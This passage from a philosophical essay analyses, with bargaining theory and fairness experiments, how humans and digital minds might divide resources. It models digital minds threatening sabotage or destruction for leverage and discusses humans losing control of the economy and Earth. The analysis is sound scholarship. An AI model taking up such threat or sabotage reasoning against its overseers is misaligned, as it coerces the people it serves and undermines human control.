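| Both | 0.05 | 0.25 | 40% |

Each side does better by threatening, whatever the other does. If both threaten, the human share is the same as if neither does, but a breakdown in talks would waste 70% of all resources instead of 20%.

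A one-sided ability to do harm is worse. If the digital side's sabotage would lower the human payoff by 50 points and humans could make no threat in return, the human fallback would be −0.2 and the digital fallback 0.4. Humans would then get 20%, less than the 30% they would have held if the two sides had left each other alone. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on bargains between agents in distant parts of the universe, notes more generally that with Nash's threats, a player can end up worse off than in an equilibrium where everyone acts separately. The argument that a bargain must benefit everyone who accepts it therefore fails here, because humans would be better off than if the threat were carried out but worse off than if they had never met the other side.

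Nash's method also favours whichever side minds destruction less. If the digital side could threaten to destroy everything, the method would give humans a share of zero, because if the threat were carried out, humans would lose 10.3 and the digital side would lose the 0.5 it had in the standoff.

Once talks have failed, carrying out a threat of sabotage only makes the saboteur poorer, so Nash's game needs something that forces both sides to do as they said. Abreu and Pearce (2015) argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's one-off game if the players repeat the game indefinitely and can sign contracts. This makes the threat baseline harder to dismiss as a forecast for two populations that will deal with each other for a very long time. It applies less to rival moral views within one person,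 who would have to carry out any harm that one view threatened against another.

Threats could destroy value as well as make the division lopsided. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, argues that trade between groups with different values could produce a very good future, but that threats could undo this. In one of its examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice, who doesn't, can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. If Bob complies, Alice spends the resources on things he considers worthless. If he refuses, the animals suffer. Bob would probably prefer a world without Alice to either outcome.

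Even rare threats could matter a great deal if the sides carry some of them out. On many moral views, bad things weigh more than good things, or take fewer resources to produce in large amounts. Suppose that 1% of all resources went to carrying out threats, and that each unit did 100 times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. The harm would slightly outweigh everything good in the other 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that threats could eliminate most of the value of these futures or make them worse than extinction. They think a mostly great future would remain likely despite some executed threats only if there is a limit to how good the future can be, good and bad count together in one total, and bad things don't weigh very heavily.

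Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to those who are willing. They say that they haven't studied the subject in depth and that little public work on it exists, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. They therefore warn how bad the outcome could be but don't estimate how likely it is. Still, their argument points to a problem with using threats as the baseline, because anyone who expects this has a reason to build the means of threatening beforehand, unless something makes those threats worthless.

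### An option that nobody wants

The anti-utopia point needs no threats, but it can move when the list of options grows, as in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example of the grant-maker. The four proposals have these values on two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans:

| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
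| Leaflets that promote veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiment, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0). With equal credences, the eradication project then wins, with gains of 5 and 9 and a product of 45. Cash transfers have a product of zero because they are the worst of the three proposals for the view that counts all animals. Adding the rat experiment moves the point to (−50, 0). The eradication project then has gains of 65 and 9, with a product of 585, and cash transfers have gains of 60 and 10, with a product of 600. Cash transfers therefore win, and no mixture of proposals has a higher product.

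The view on which the rat experiment is very bad therefore loses 5 points just because someone proposed the experiment. Adding extinction to the list of possible futures likewise takes humans from 50% to nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to count only options on the Pareto frontier. It rests on a requirement they call independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives: if one option is worse than another for at least one view and better for none, its presence shouldn't affect the choice among the rest. This requirement is hard to reject. It is weaker than Nash's axiom about irrelevant alternatives, which is easier to dispute. But it isn't enough alone, because it applies only to problems with the same disagreement point, and a dominated option could still move that point. Counting only options on the frontier prevents this.

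When humans and digital minds divide resources, the remedy removes the destruction of everything from the list of options and moves the anti-utopia point to (0, 0). Like the lottery, this remedy fails if killing all humans would free resources for digital minds.

The remedy also doesn't help forecast what two populations would do. In Salib and Goldstein's model, both sides prefer peace to mutual attack, so mutual attack is far from the frontier, but it is still the only equilibrium. So failed talks can lead to an outcome that nobody wants.

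### Ignoring holdings and penalising dread

The best argument for assuming that disagreement would destroy everything is that neither side then gets credit for what it holds, including the proceeds of forced digital labour. As with the lottery, neither side would gain by seizing territory or passing ownership laws before the talks. It would also be unnecessary to forecast the winner of a fight, and a stronger side would gain nothing from its strength.

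The argument against this baseline is that it penalises the side with more to lose. If a pianist and a singer had to divide a sum of money, and each would lose a hand if they failed to agree, the pianist would accept a much worse deal than the singer would. But few people would think the pianist deserves less of the money. If anything, we usually give more weight to the person with more at stake. A destruction baseline instead gives humans a smaller share the more they value their survival.

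Setting both fallbacks at zero gives neither side credit for its holdings and penalizes neither for fearing extinction, because extinction isn't part of the baseline. For a person weighing moral views, this seems clearly better than using destruction itself. But the weight alone then determines the split, since under linear values the human share equals w. That weight can be a credence when the parties are moral views, but for populations there still has to be a reason to give humans a weight of one half rather than one tenth. Appealing to relative power would bring back the influence of strength that the baseline was meant to remove.

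## Baselines that exclude force and unjust holdings

If relative power sets the baseline or the weights, the stronger side gets more because it is stronger. Philosophers objected to this soon after Nash's papers appeared, in a dispute about two musicians. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, used game theory to arbitrate between a classical pianist, Luke, and a jazz trumpeter, Matthew, neighbours who disturb each other's playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their payoffs on a scale from 0 for each man's worst outcome to 1 for his best:

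| | Value to Luke | Value to Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play at once | 0 | 1/9 |

Braithwaite took both playing at once as the disagreement point. That is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, who would rather play through the noise than have neither of them play. Matthew therefore has a threat advantage, and Braithwaite gave him 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. The Nash solution with equal weights gives Luke only one evening in 14. If the disagreement point were silence, it would give him 13 evenings in 42, or about 31%.

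Rawls replied to Braithwaite in a footnote to *Justice as Fairness* (1958). He imagined Matthew as a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays at the same time, and Luke as a violinist who plays sonatas. Matthew then loses nothing if they fail to agree, so on Braithwaite's analysis it is fair for him to play whenever he likes. Rawls concluded that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness."

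Rawls argues that we can't work out what is fair by starting from a particular dispute and taking the parties' preferences and relative positions as given. The parties should first agree on principles for judging complaints, knowing that the same principles will bind them later in circumstances they can't foresee. They would then choose as if an enemy were going to assign them their place. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls lists political power, wealth and native endowment alongside threat advantage. Rawls says there that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. By that standard, neither present holdings nor the expected result of a war could serve as the baseline.

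Rawls's 1958 account assumes that the parties are equal enough in power that none can normally dominate the others. That may not be true of humans and digital minds. A side that expects always to be stronger has little to fear from a principle that rewards strength. Rawls could answer that the procedure is meant to capture what having a morality involves, whether or not the strong would accept it.

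Shulman and Bostrom consider methods that give every agent's preferences equal weight, and object that such methods would count a digital thermostat as much as a complex mind. The methods would also give powerful agents with good alternatives no more than agents who lack both power and good alternatives, so the powerful might refuse to cooperate. Bargaining solves this second problem because it gives more to agents with more power, but for the same reason Shulman and Bostrom worry that it comes close to "might makes right".

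### Where Buchanan, Gauthier and Rawls would start

A theorist can answer these worries and still keep the bargain by changing its starting point. The economist James Buchanan declined to do so. *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of Buchanan's 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*, describes two people who share an island without any law. Each divides his effort between producing goods, guarding his stores and raiding the other's. They reach an equilibrium in which neither can do better by changing only his own behaviour. Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution, a term from the economist Winston Bush, and treats it as the only basis from which the two could negotiate. Both would gain by agreeing to put less effort into attack and defence, and that agreement could lead to property rights.

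Buchanan's natural distribution differs from the expected result of a war because it is a continuing state that each person can roughly predict, but it can be just as unequal. He accepts that the strong might let the weak produce goods and then seize nearly everything. The first contract could then resemble slavery, with the weak agreeing to work in exchange for somewhat more than bare subsistence. He presents this mainly to explain how rights could emerge among unequal people, so it is more a claim about what the parties would accept than a rival theory of fairness.

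The philosopher David Gauthier also wanted to derive morality from rational bargaining, but in *Morals by agreement* (1986) he rejects both Buchanan's natural distribution and the economist John Harsanyi's use of the threat point, the fallback that Nash's method of chosen threats produces. He replaces them with a proviso, adapted from Locke, that nobody may bring to the bargain what they gained by making others worse off. Gauthier argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, because it depends on ideologies, historical accidents and differences in technology. A party that submitted only because it was weak has little reason to keep the agreement once it is no longer weak.

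Several details of the proviso affect the human share. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, explains that Gauthier measures "worse off" against what a person could expect if the other party were absent. Failing to help someone doesn't violate the proviso, and neither does harming them when necessary to avoid a loss of one's own. Someone who takes the fruits of another's labour owes full compensation, enough to leave the other with no net loss, but not the market price.

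Equal division sets each side's fallback at half of all resources, regardless of current holdings. Rawls suggests that people who cannot win special advantages for themselves might accept equality as an initial principle. Under this baseline, no resources are wasted if bargaining fails, so humans get 50% whatever the bargaining weights and however satiable their values are. With both fallbacks at zero, humans with satiable values got only 1.1% on the fitted power curve.

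Rawls would let the parties depart from an equal split if everyone gained. Suppose digital minds could make the total six times as large if they controlled 90% of it. Humans would then own 10% of the new total, which equals 60% of the original total, compared with the 50% they had before.

An equal split also depends on who counts as a party. With 10 billion humans and 990 billion digital minds, equal shares for each individual would leave humans with 1% of the resources.

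### Testing the proviso on a digital workforce

Take the earlier example of the present course, in which humans hold 0.25 of all resources, including 0.15 from digital labour, and mistreatment puts the digital fallback at −0.20. Suppose also that ending the mistreatment leaves humans no worse off. The table uses linear values and equal weights.

| Starting point | Human fallback | Digital fallback | Human share |
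|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan: whatever force secures | 0.25 | −0.20 | 72.5% |
| Gauthier, if digital minds could have produced nothing without humans | 0.25 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Gauthier, if digital minds could have produced 0.05 without humans | 0.20 | 0.05 | 57.5% |
| Each side keeps whatever its labour produced | 0.10 | 0.15 | 47.5% |
| Equal division | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

The proviso lowers the human share by 10 to 15 percentage points, and most or all of that comes from ending the mistreatment. Humans may still keep much of what digital labour produced, because full compensation only has to match what the digital minds could have had on their own. If the digital minds could have produced 0.05 alone, humans owe them 0.05 and keep the other 0.10. A rule that gave digital minds the full value of what they produced would lower the human share by another 10 points.

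For minds that humans built, the comparison with human absence is hard to interpret, since without humans they wouldn't exist. If never existing counts as 0, the proviso protects digital minds very weakly, because a life barely above 0 satisfies it and humans may keep everything that the digital minds produce. Most people wouldn't accept this reasoning from parents who put their children to work, kept the proceeds, and argued that the children would otherwise never have been born.

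Past mistreatment needs a separate correction because the harm is the same with or without a deal, so it drops out of the Nash formula unless someone compensates for it. Suppose that digital minds could have produced nothing alone, and that past work and suffering have left them 0.20 worse off than they would have been without humans. Full compensation would transfer 0.20 of resources to them and leave humans with 0.05. The human share under the Nash formula would then be 42.5%, lower than in any row of the table. A baseline that only stops current wrongs can therefore produce a very different split from one that also repairs past ones.

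The proviso doesn't always favour digital minds over humans or the weak over the strong. Gauthier treats differences in ability as a legitimate part of what each person brings to the bargain. If digital minds could produce 0.60 on their own hardware and humans could produce only 0.10, the human share would be 25%, even if nobody had ever used force. Lehning contrasts this with Rawls, who sees no sense in working out what each person would have had outside society and adjusting their benefits to match. Gauthier and Rawls disagree about whether being more productive gives a party a claim before any agreement. Humans might prefer Gauthier's answer now but Rawls's later, if digital minds become the more productive party.

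Lehning also objects that Gauthier grounds morality in agreement but doesn't derive the most important rights from it, because the parties already have those rights when they start bargaining. He suggests two agreements, one to settle the starting point and another to divide the gains. This would make the theory more consistent, but the first agreement would need its own starting point, unless the parties made it under conditions like those Rawls describes.

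Another weakness is that the proviso protects only those who take part in cooperation. In a passage Lehning quotes, Gauthier narrows the ban from taking advantage of "any other persons" to taking advantage of any other co-operator. A digital mind with nothing to offer gets no protection, so the proviso doesn't answer Shulman and Bostrom's complaint that bargaining gives no guidance on helping the vulnerable.

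The proviso also works badly for things that nobody made, such as distant galaxies. Without digital minds, humans might eventually settle all of them, and digital minds might do the same without humans. Each side's fallback would then be all the galaxies, so the two fallbacks would add up to twice what there is to divide. Buchanan notes a similar effect when his two islanders draw on the same natural resources. Gauthier's exception for avoiding one's own losses seems to let both sides take the galaxies, which leaves open who owns them.

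### Fallbacks that something protects

Even a fair fallback is worth little to a side that can't keep it. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that bargaining theory has no canonical disagreement point. The standard axioms of utility theory leave the zero of each agent's scale arbitrary, so the utilities alone don't determine which outcome counts as no deal. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both take a constant disagreement point as given, but in practice, what people get after talks fail depends on how they behaved during them. For example, someone who makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation may be arrested instead of returning to work.

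A constant fallback therefore needs something to shield it from the negotiation. For many people, this is their home, which they can return to whatever happened at the table. Critch generalises the idea to boundaries that separate a living system from its surroundings, such as skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. To find the fallback, Critch would ask what already protects each party:

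- Is there a physical barrier, and is it strong?
- If not, is there a social convention that protects the boundary?
- If not, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of them they would be?

A "yes" to the last question is much weaker protection than a wall, because it gives the parties a reason to respect a boundary but doesn't stop anyone who ignores that reason. In a comment on Critch's essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests that boundaries may come in layers. If a bargain would breach one layer, the conflict escalates and the parties bargain again from a tighter, less comfortable one. For example, humans might lose control of the wider economy and bargain from Earth, then lose Earth and bargain from whatever still protected human bodies. If so, each side has a series of fallbacks, and the disagreement point depends on how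 far the conflict has already gone.

These questions are awkward for a digital mind that runs on somebody else's hardware. A human who walks out of a negotiation keeps their body and its abilities, but a digital mind can't leave unless it has another machine to run on. The owner can pause or copy it, read its memory, or change its preferences. A firewall keeps outsiders off the owner's network but doesn't protect a mind inside the network from the owner. Current law doesn't protect it either, because the law treats the mind as part of the machine, which is the owner's property.

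That leaves the veil of ignorance. People who didn't know whether they would be the owner or the mind would presumably want some protection for the mind, but they could draw its boundary in several places. In the example of the digital workforce, suppose now that the 0.15 is a continuing income that stops when the digital minds stop working:

| What the boundary protects | Human fallback | Digital fallback | Human share |
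|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | −0.20 | 72.5% |
| The mind: nobody may run it or alter it against its will | 0.10 | 0 | 55% |
| The mind, and enough hardware to produce 0.05 for itself | 0.10 | 0.05 | 52.5% |

The right to stop matters most, because using it ends both the mistreatment and the income from the mind's work. But a stopped mind is only stored data, so it can't bargain and needs someone to preserve and restart it. The right would mean little if the owner could leave the mind stopped, or delete it to make room for a more willing worker.

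A right to hardware avoids this but limits the owner's property rights. Tenancy law is a partial model, since it can restrict eviction without transferring ownership to the tenant. A right to move to another host would burden the owner less, provided some host would accept the mind. Any workable boundary would also have to protect the mind's preferences, because an owner who could edit them could determine the outcome of the bargain.

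### Rules for handling threats

Some bargaining rules deal with threats directly instead of asking for a fixed baseline. Critch mentions one by Kalai and Kalai, the "coco" value, short for cooperative-competitive. It splits a game into a part in which the two sides work as a team and a part in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In this example, each number is an amount of resources, with the human payoff first:

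| | Digital minds work | Digital minds sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans work** | 50, 50 | 20, 40 |
| **Humans sabotage** | 45, 35 | 15, 25 |

Together the two sides can produce at most 100, so the cooperative part gives each of them 50. The competitive part is half the difference between the human and digital payoffs. This is 0 if both work, −10 if only the digital minds sabotage, +5 if only the humans do, and −5 if both do. Humans want this number high and the digital side wants it low, so both choose sabotage in the competitive part, which gives −5. The coco value is therefore 45 for humans and 55 for the digital side. Both sides actually work, and humans transfer 5 units to the digital side because it could do more damage.

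The coco value has no fixed disagreement point, but it still rewards threats. With linear values and equal weights, it gives the same division here as Nash's method of chosen threats. If the digital side improved its sabotage so that humans would lose 50 units instead of 30, the human share would fall from 45 to 35, and the digital side would gain those 10 units without carrying out the sabotage.

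A threat-resistant rule would remove this reward. In the example, each side does better by working than by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so without bargaining each would end up with 50. That division already uses all the resources, so a rule that ignored threats would leave it unchanged. The ROSE value, which the pseudonymous writer Diffractor proposed in 2022, is an attempt at such a rule. It can work between populations only if the threatened side actually refuses to give in. If humans would give in once sabotage began, the digital side could still gain by starting it.

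The coco value also assumes transferable utility, meaning that the sides can pass value to each other through something like money. In the comments on Critch's essay, John Wentworth points out that this requires only that the amounts be small enough for each side's utility to be roughly linear in money, without any comparison of one side's well-being with the other's. Daniel Kokotajlo objects that this condition fails in the games that matter most, such as superintelligences deciding what to do with the resources of the cosmos. Wentworth guesses that linearity at the margin may be enough, but hasn't worked it out.

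Kokotajlo's objection matters in this example. If humans value resources on the fitted power curve, and the Nash solution starts from the outcome in which both sides sabotage, humans get about 39 units instead of 45. The digital side's threats then leave humans with 11 fewer units than they would get under peaceful work, more than twice the loss in the linear case. A threat-resistant rule would therefore be worth more to satiable humans than the coco value implies.

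### Which outcome counts as free of threats

Johannes Treutlein compares baselines with and without threats in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The baseline without threats is a Nash equilibrium, in which each party does what is best by its own values given what the others do. In one example, two players would get 3 each in equilibrium, and both could get 4 by cooperating. One player can also take a harmful action that would leave it with 2 and the other with −3. With the equilibrium as the baseline, the Nash bargaining solution gives each player 4. With the threat as the baseline, the threatener gets 4.75 and the victim gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 the victim would have had without any agreement.

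Treutlein gives two reasons to doubt the threat baseline. It relies on commitments that humans often can't make credibly, and it can produce agreements through coercion, which it seems reasonable to expect rational agents to refuse. If so, someone facing a committed threat should not measure the gains from a deal against the threatened outcome. The agents in Treutlein's model never communicate, so explicit threats play no role there. Humans and digital minds would be in contact, and some digital minds might be much better than humans at making binding commitments. That would make the first reason much weaker, but the objection to coercion would still apply.

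A baseline can also exclude threats and still be unjust. On the present course, humans use digital labour because it benefits them, not to improve their bargaining position. This arrangement could be a Nash equilibrium without any threats, and it would still give humans 72.5%. This is why Gauthier rejects both Buchanan's baseline and the threat point.

Whether something counts as a threat depends on the baseline. Treutlein notes that distinguishing extortion from fair trade requires some assumption about the default outcome. If the default is that digital minds work without pay, a strike is a harm they inflict to extract concessions, but if the default is that nobody may use their labour without consent, a strike is only a refusal to trade. A rule against threats therefore can't replace a theory of what each side is entitled to.

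With more than two parties, the equilibrium baseline has another problem. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues its own aims. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating, which leaves the third with 5. No feasible deal gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, so any deal that gave the third player at least its equilibrium payoff of 15 would give the other two a reason to break away. Humans could be in the third player's position if they benefited from two digital factions failing to coordinate.

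Treutlein suggests a different baseline that involves no threats and keeps the agreement stable. Each party's fallback is the best it can achieve if the others respond with the efficient compromise among themselves that is worst for it. In the example, this lowers the third player's fallback from 15 to 5. The other two have only stopped doing things that happened to help that player, without threatening it or taking anything it made, and Gauthier's proviso would also allow this. Treutlein leaves the choice of baseline open.

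## What people judge fair when one side has the better fallback

Rawls denied that dividing resources by threat advantage is fair, and Gauthier would let some advantages count in a bargain but not others. In experiments by psychologists and economists, people with no such theory to defend often accept that the side with the better fallback should get a better deal, at least when they see the case as a bargain.

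### Who should do the unpleasant part

Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well, and Sam has dropped a cheap watch down the same one. To get both back, one of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Sam has more bargaining power, because he would lose little if they both went home without them. *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* (Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2024) reports five experiments that used this story and eleven others. The researchers recruited 3,025 people in the United States and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

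Participants rated one man's behaviour from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 100 (extremely appropriate), with 50 as neutral. Everyone read the same story, and only the names in the question changed. Sam asking Frank to go down the well scored 62.1 on average, while Frank asking Sam scored 38.6. The gap was widest in a story about two colleagues closing a deal that would earn only one of them a $100,000 bonus (73.3 against 29.8). It was narrowest in a story about two painters caught in the rain, where one could lose months of work and the other half an hour's (53.3 against 48.6), a difference that could be due to chance.

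Seven of the stories mostly varied the stakes, meaning how much each man would lose without a deal. The other five varied the alternatives, such as whether each man could easily find another business partner. The last column of the table gives the effect size, the gap between the ratings divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Behaviour rated | What differed between the men | Stronger man | Weaker man | Effect size |
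|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the other to do it | Mostly stakes | 60.3 | 42.1 | 0.67 |
| Refusing to do it | Mostly stakes | 53.2 | 32.2 | 0.81 |
| Refusing, average of five moral ratings | Mostly stakes | 46.4 | 31.4 | 0.73 |
| Asking, average of five moral ratings | Alternatives | 54.5 | 51.9 | 0.13 |
| Refusing, average of five moral ratings | Alternatives | 40.9 | 31.9 | 0.44 |

The stronger man's refusal scored close to 50 at best, so participants tolerated it more than they approved of it. When the men differed only in their alternatives, participants disapproved of both men's refusals, but they disapproved more strongly of the weaker man's.

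Alternatives also seem to matter less than stakes. Controlling resources is an alternative, so if this is right, people might give humans less credit for it than the Nash formula does. But the two sets of stories differed in other ways, and one of the first seven stories also varied the alternatives. Two men share a cab, and one could get home by train about an hour sooner than the other. The effect size for asking in that story was 0.59, so the weaker results may have more to do with the particular stories than with alternatives.

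Le Pargneux and Cushman tested whether the size of the gap matters by varying how much the weaker man had at stake, for example by making his bonus $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000, and asking participants to rate his refusal. They expected the ratings to fall as his position got worse, but the averages hardly changed (32.8, 30.8 and 31.3). In a Nash bargain, by contrast, the size of the gap is crucial. The experiment covered only refusals by the weaker man, so the stronger man's freedom to refuse might still grow with his advantage.

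These results complicate the earlier case of the pianist and the singer, who would each lose a hand if they failed to divide a sum of money. In that case, it seemed unfair to give the pianist less for having more to lose. Yet participants thought it more appropriate for Frank, who also has more to lose, to go down the well. One possible reason is that Frank gets back something more valuable, so it seems fair for him to do more of the work. Le Pargneux and Cushman think many participants may have used this rule of thumb without thinking about bargaining power. They add that even an egalitarian might accept a rule that whoever has more at stake should act. Another difference between the cases is that the pianist's extra loss comes from a penalty for disagreement, whereas Frank dropped the ring himself.

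### A bargain or a donation

The question for humans and digital minds is how to divide resources, whereas the stories about wells and cabs concern effort. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) asked uninvolved people for the morally best split of a fixed amount between two unequal parties. The parties were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation in one study and could trade with a third party in the other. In both studies, the judgments overwhelmingly favoured the advantaged party, and standard bargaining models predicted them precisely. When the money was a donation, the judgments reversed. A preprint of the work, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, reports 887 participants.

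The same inequality can lead to a larger or a smaller share for the better-off person, as this example (not from the study) shows. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree, and without a deal one would get $40 and the other nothing. The Nash solution with equal weights and linear values gives the first person $70 and the second $30. Now suppose a donor has $100 to give to two people, one of whom already has $40. A donor who wants them to end up equal gives that person $30 and the other $70.

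*Hard bargains and even splits* reports the same reversal among 6,304 participants in nine countries, so it isn't limited to Americans. Their judgments in bargaining cases again fitted bargaining theory closely. Roberts-Gaal wrote, when announcing a new preprint in May 2025, that moral judgment sometimes takes the form of the Nash bargaining solution. In the donation cases, though, people wanted equality or redistribution.

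The human share would depend on whether people see the division as a bargain or a distribution. Suppose humans hold 25% of all resources, digital minds hold nothing, and the remaining 75% is unclaimed. If people see a bargain and apply the Nash solution with linear values and equal weights, each side gets half of the unclaimed resources, which leaves humans with 62.5% of the total. If they see a distribution and want both sides to end up with equal shares, digital minds get two thirds of the unclaimed resources and humans end up with 50% of the total.

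Dividing resources between humans and digital minds can reasonably be seen as either a bargain or a donation. It looks like a bargain if nothing can happen until both populations consent, and more like a donation if a single institution is deciding who may settle empty galaxies or one person is weighing rival moral views. People might therefore endorse a baseline that rewards present holdings when a negotiator describes the choice, but reject it when a trustee describes the same choice.

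### Bargaining for real money

Outsiders who judge a split lose nothing by favouring either side. Experiments with real money test how much a better fallback changes the agreements people reach.

With equal weights and linear values, each extra £1 in your fallback should get you another 50p in the deal. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) tested this with 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen. Pairs divided £10 in each of five bargaining rounds. Before bargaining, each person spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15p to their fallback.

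In some pairs, both people named a demand at the same moment and got only their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than £10. Other pairs had about two minutes to exchange offers by computer. In about a quarter of cases, one person's fallback was above £5, so an even split would have paid that person less than the fallback.

When people made simultaneous demands and neither fallback was above £5, the fallbacks affected agreements much less than the theory predicts. Agreements came closer to the prediction when people exchanged offers instead, or when one side's fallback was above £5. People exploited their positions about as fully as the theory predicts only when both conditions held.

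In an earlier experiment from 2013, Anbarci and Feltovich assigned the fallbacks at random, between 5% and 45% of the money. The fallbacks affected people's shares about 40% as much as predicted when both sides made simultaneous demands, and about 60% as much when they could exchange offers. If humans and digital minds behaved the same way, and humans had a fallback of 25% while digital minds had none, humans would get about 55% with simultaneous demands or 57.5% with exchanged offers, instead of the predicted 62.5%.

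The shortfall may come from a sense of fairness, from the need to coordinate, or from both. Two people who have to name their demands simultaneously risk losing the deal if they guess wrong, and an even split is the obvious guess. That may be why simultaneous demands produced the weakest response. Anbarci and Feltovich take no position on how much of the effect comes from each cause.

People sometimes agree to an equal split when they would get more by refusing to deal. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, described by Anbarci and Feltovich, chance gave one person in each pair a fallback of roughly 80% of the money and the other little or nothing. The Nash solution would give the favoured person about 90%. Many pairs split the money evenly, so the favoured person gave up about 30% of the total by agreeing to a deal. But the pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record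 of their agreement, which may have made it embarrassing to insist on more.

In 1985, Hoffman and Spitzer tested whether people would use a bargaining advantage more if they had earned it. They assigned the favoured position either at random or to the winner of a game of skill, and varied whether the instructions made clear that using the advantage was acceptable. People used their advantage only when they had earned it and been told that using it was acceptable, and being told mattered more than earning it. Even then, the favoured person got less on average than their fallback would have given them, though Anbarci and Feltovich again suspect that a lack of anonymity explains this.

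An advantage that seems earned may also come partly from a head start. In the Aberdeen experiment, half of the participants worked on strings that averaged 3.5 or 4.5 letters, while the other half worked on strings that averaged 6.5 or 7.5. Nobody explained this difference to them. Their fallbacks therefore depended partly on effort and partly on a head start the experimenters arranged. Human holdings would be a similar mixture, since people worked for many of them but also existed before digital minds. Anbarci and Feltovich didn't compare earned fallbacks with assigned ones, so their experiment can't show how much the feeling of having earned something matters.

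### Options that people would not take

*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle that a weak outside option doesn't affect the deal. The principle's predictions performed well compared with those of the conventional method, which treats every outside option as the disagreement point.

Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied five features of the bargain, including the cost of delay, the risk that talks would end and whether the second person to move had an outside option. The 32 combinations produced 16 different predictions, which the results largely refuted. People without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and people with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still moved in the predicted direction, by 48% to 88% of the predicted amount, depending on the measure.

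The two experiments give some support for ignoring a weak exit option when forecasting a deal between humans and digital minds, but little reason to trust the exact shares.

Improving an outside option can also backfire. In Morita and Servátka (2014), a seller could invest in an outside option before bargaining with a buyer. The investment should pay off if both care only about money, but a buyer who sees it as opportunistic may become less generous. The results broadly supported this link between opportunism and generosity. If humans rushed to claim nearby stars before talks began, digital minds with similar attitudes might offer them less than their improved fallback would otherwise secure.

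### Why popular judgment doesn't choose the baseline

The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) separates theories of how people make moral judgments from theories of how people ought to behave. Evidence that judgments follow bargaining power bears directly only on the former. It would support a power-based baseline if we had reason to think these judgments were reliable. Le Pargneux and Cushman give a reason to doubt that they are, since such intuitions may help unfair norms survive by excusing people who are already better off. They suggest that reducing inequality may require going against these intuitions.

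Someone who trusts common intuitions would also have to choose between the bargaining judgments and the donation judgments. People may be right to treat the two cases differently, because only a bargain needs consent. But we would still have to settle whether digital minds should need human consent to use things that no human owns.

The fallbacks in these experiments also arose fairly innocently. Sam did nothing to Frank to get the better position, and nobody at Aberdeen got a larger fallback by making the other person work unpaid. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether people would accept the 72.5% humans get by exploiting and mistreating digital minds. Le Pargneux and Cushman studied only cases where both men would benefit, and they think using power for extortion seems plainly wrong.

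An even split of £10 between two students is easy to recognise, but an even split between populations could mean half for each side or the same amount for each individual. The students also lose only a few pounds by being generous. People might insist on every advantage if their survival depended on the deal, or they might care less about fairness once they had all they wanted.

None of these experiments asked people to divide resources with an AI system. In one that did, the human participants would belong to one of the two sides and so would no longer be uninvolved third parties. Le Pargneux and Cushman cite earlier work in which people's views of fairness shifted in their own favour when they had money at stake. Asking digital minds as well would balance the sample, but their designers might have shaped their views of fairness.

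## Minds that do not yet exist and power that shifts over time

Unlike in the bargains discussed so far, humans may have to settle terms before any digital minds exist, and they can decline to create them if they dislike the terms. The digital minds' fallback is then never to exist, and there is no agreed way to assign that outcome a numerical value.

### Three scores for never existing

Suppose that without digital minds, humans could use 25% of all resources and the rest would go unused. Both sides have linear values and equal weights, and a payoff of 0 means existing peacefully and owning nothing.

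| Score for never existing | Digital fallback | Human share | Baselines it makes usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, the same as existing and owning nothing | 0 | 62.5% | Human control; zero for both sides |
| No value, because nobody is worse off | None | None | None until the minds exist |
| The loss that a total utilitarian delegate counts | −0.2 | 72.5% | Human control; zero for both sides; credence-weighted lottery |

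Scoring nonexistence as zero is the simplest choice. It also lets Gauthier's proviso apply, because it gives digital minds a payoff in a world without humans. Conflict still can't serve as a baseline, because minds that don't exist can't fight.

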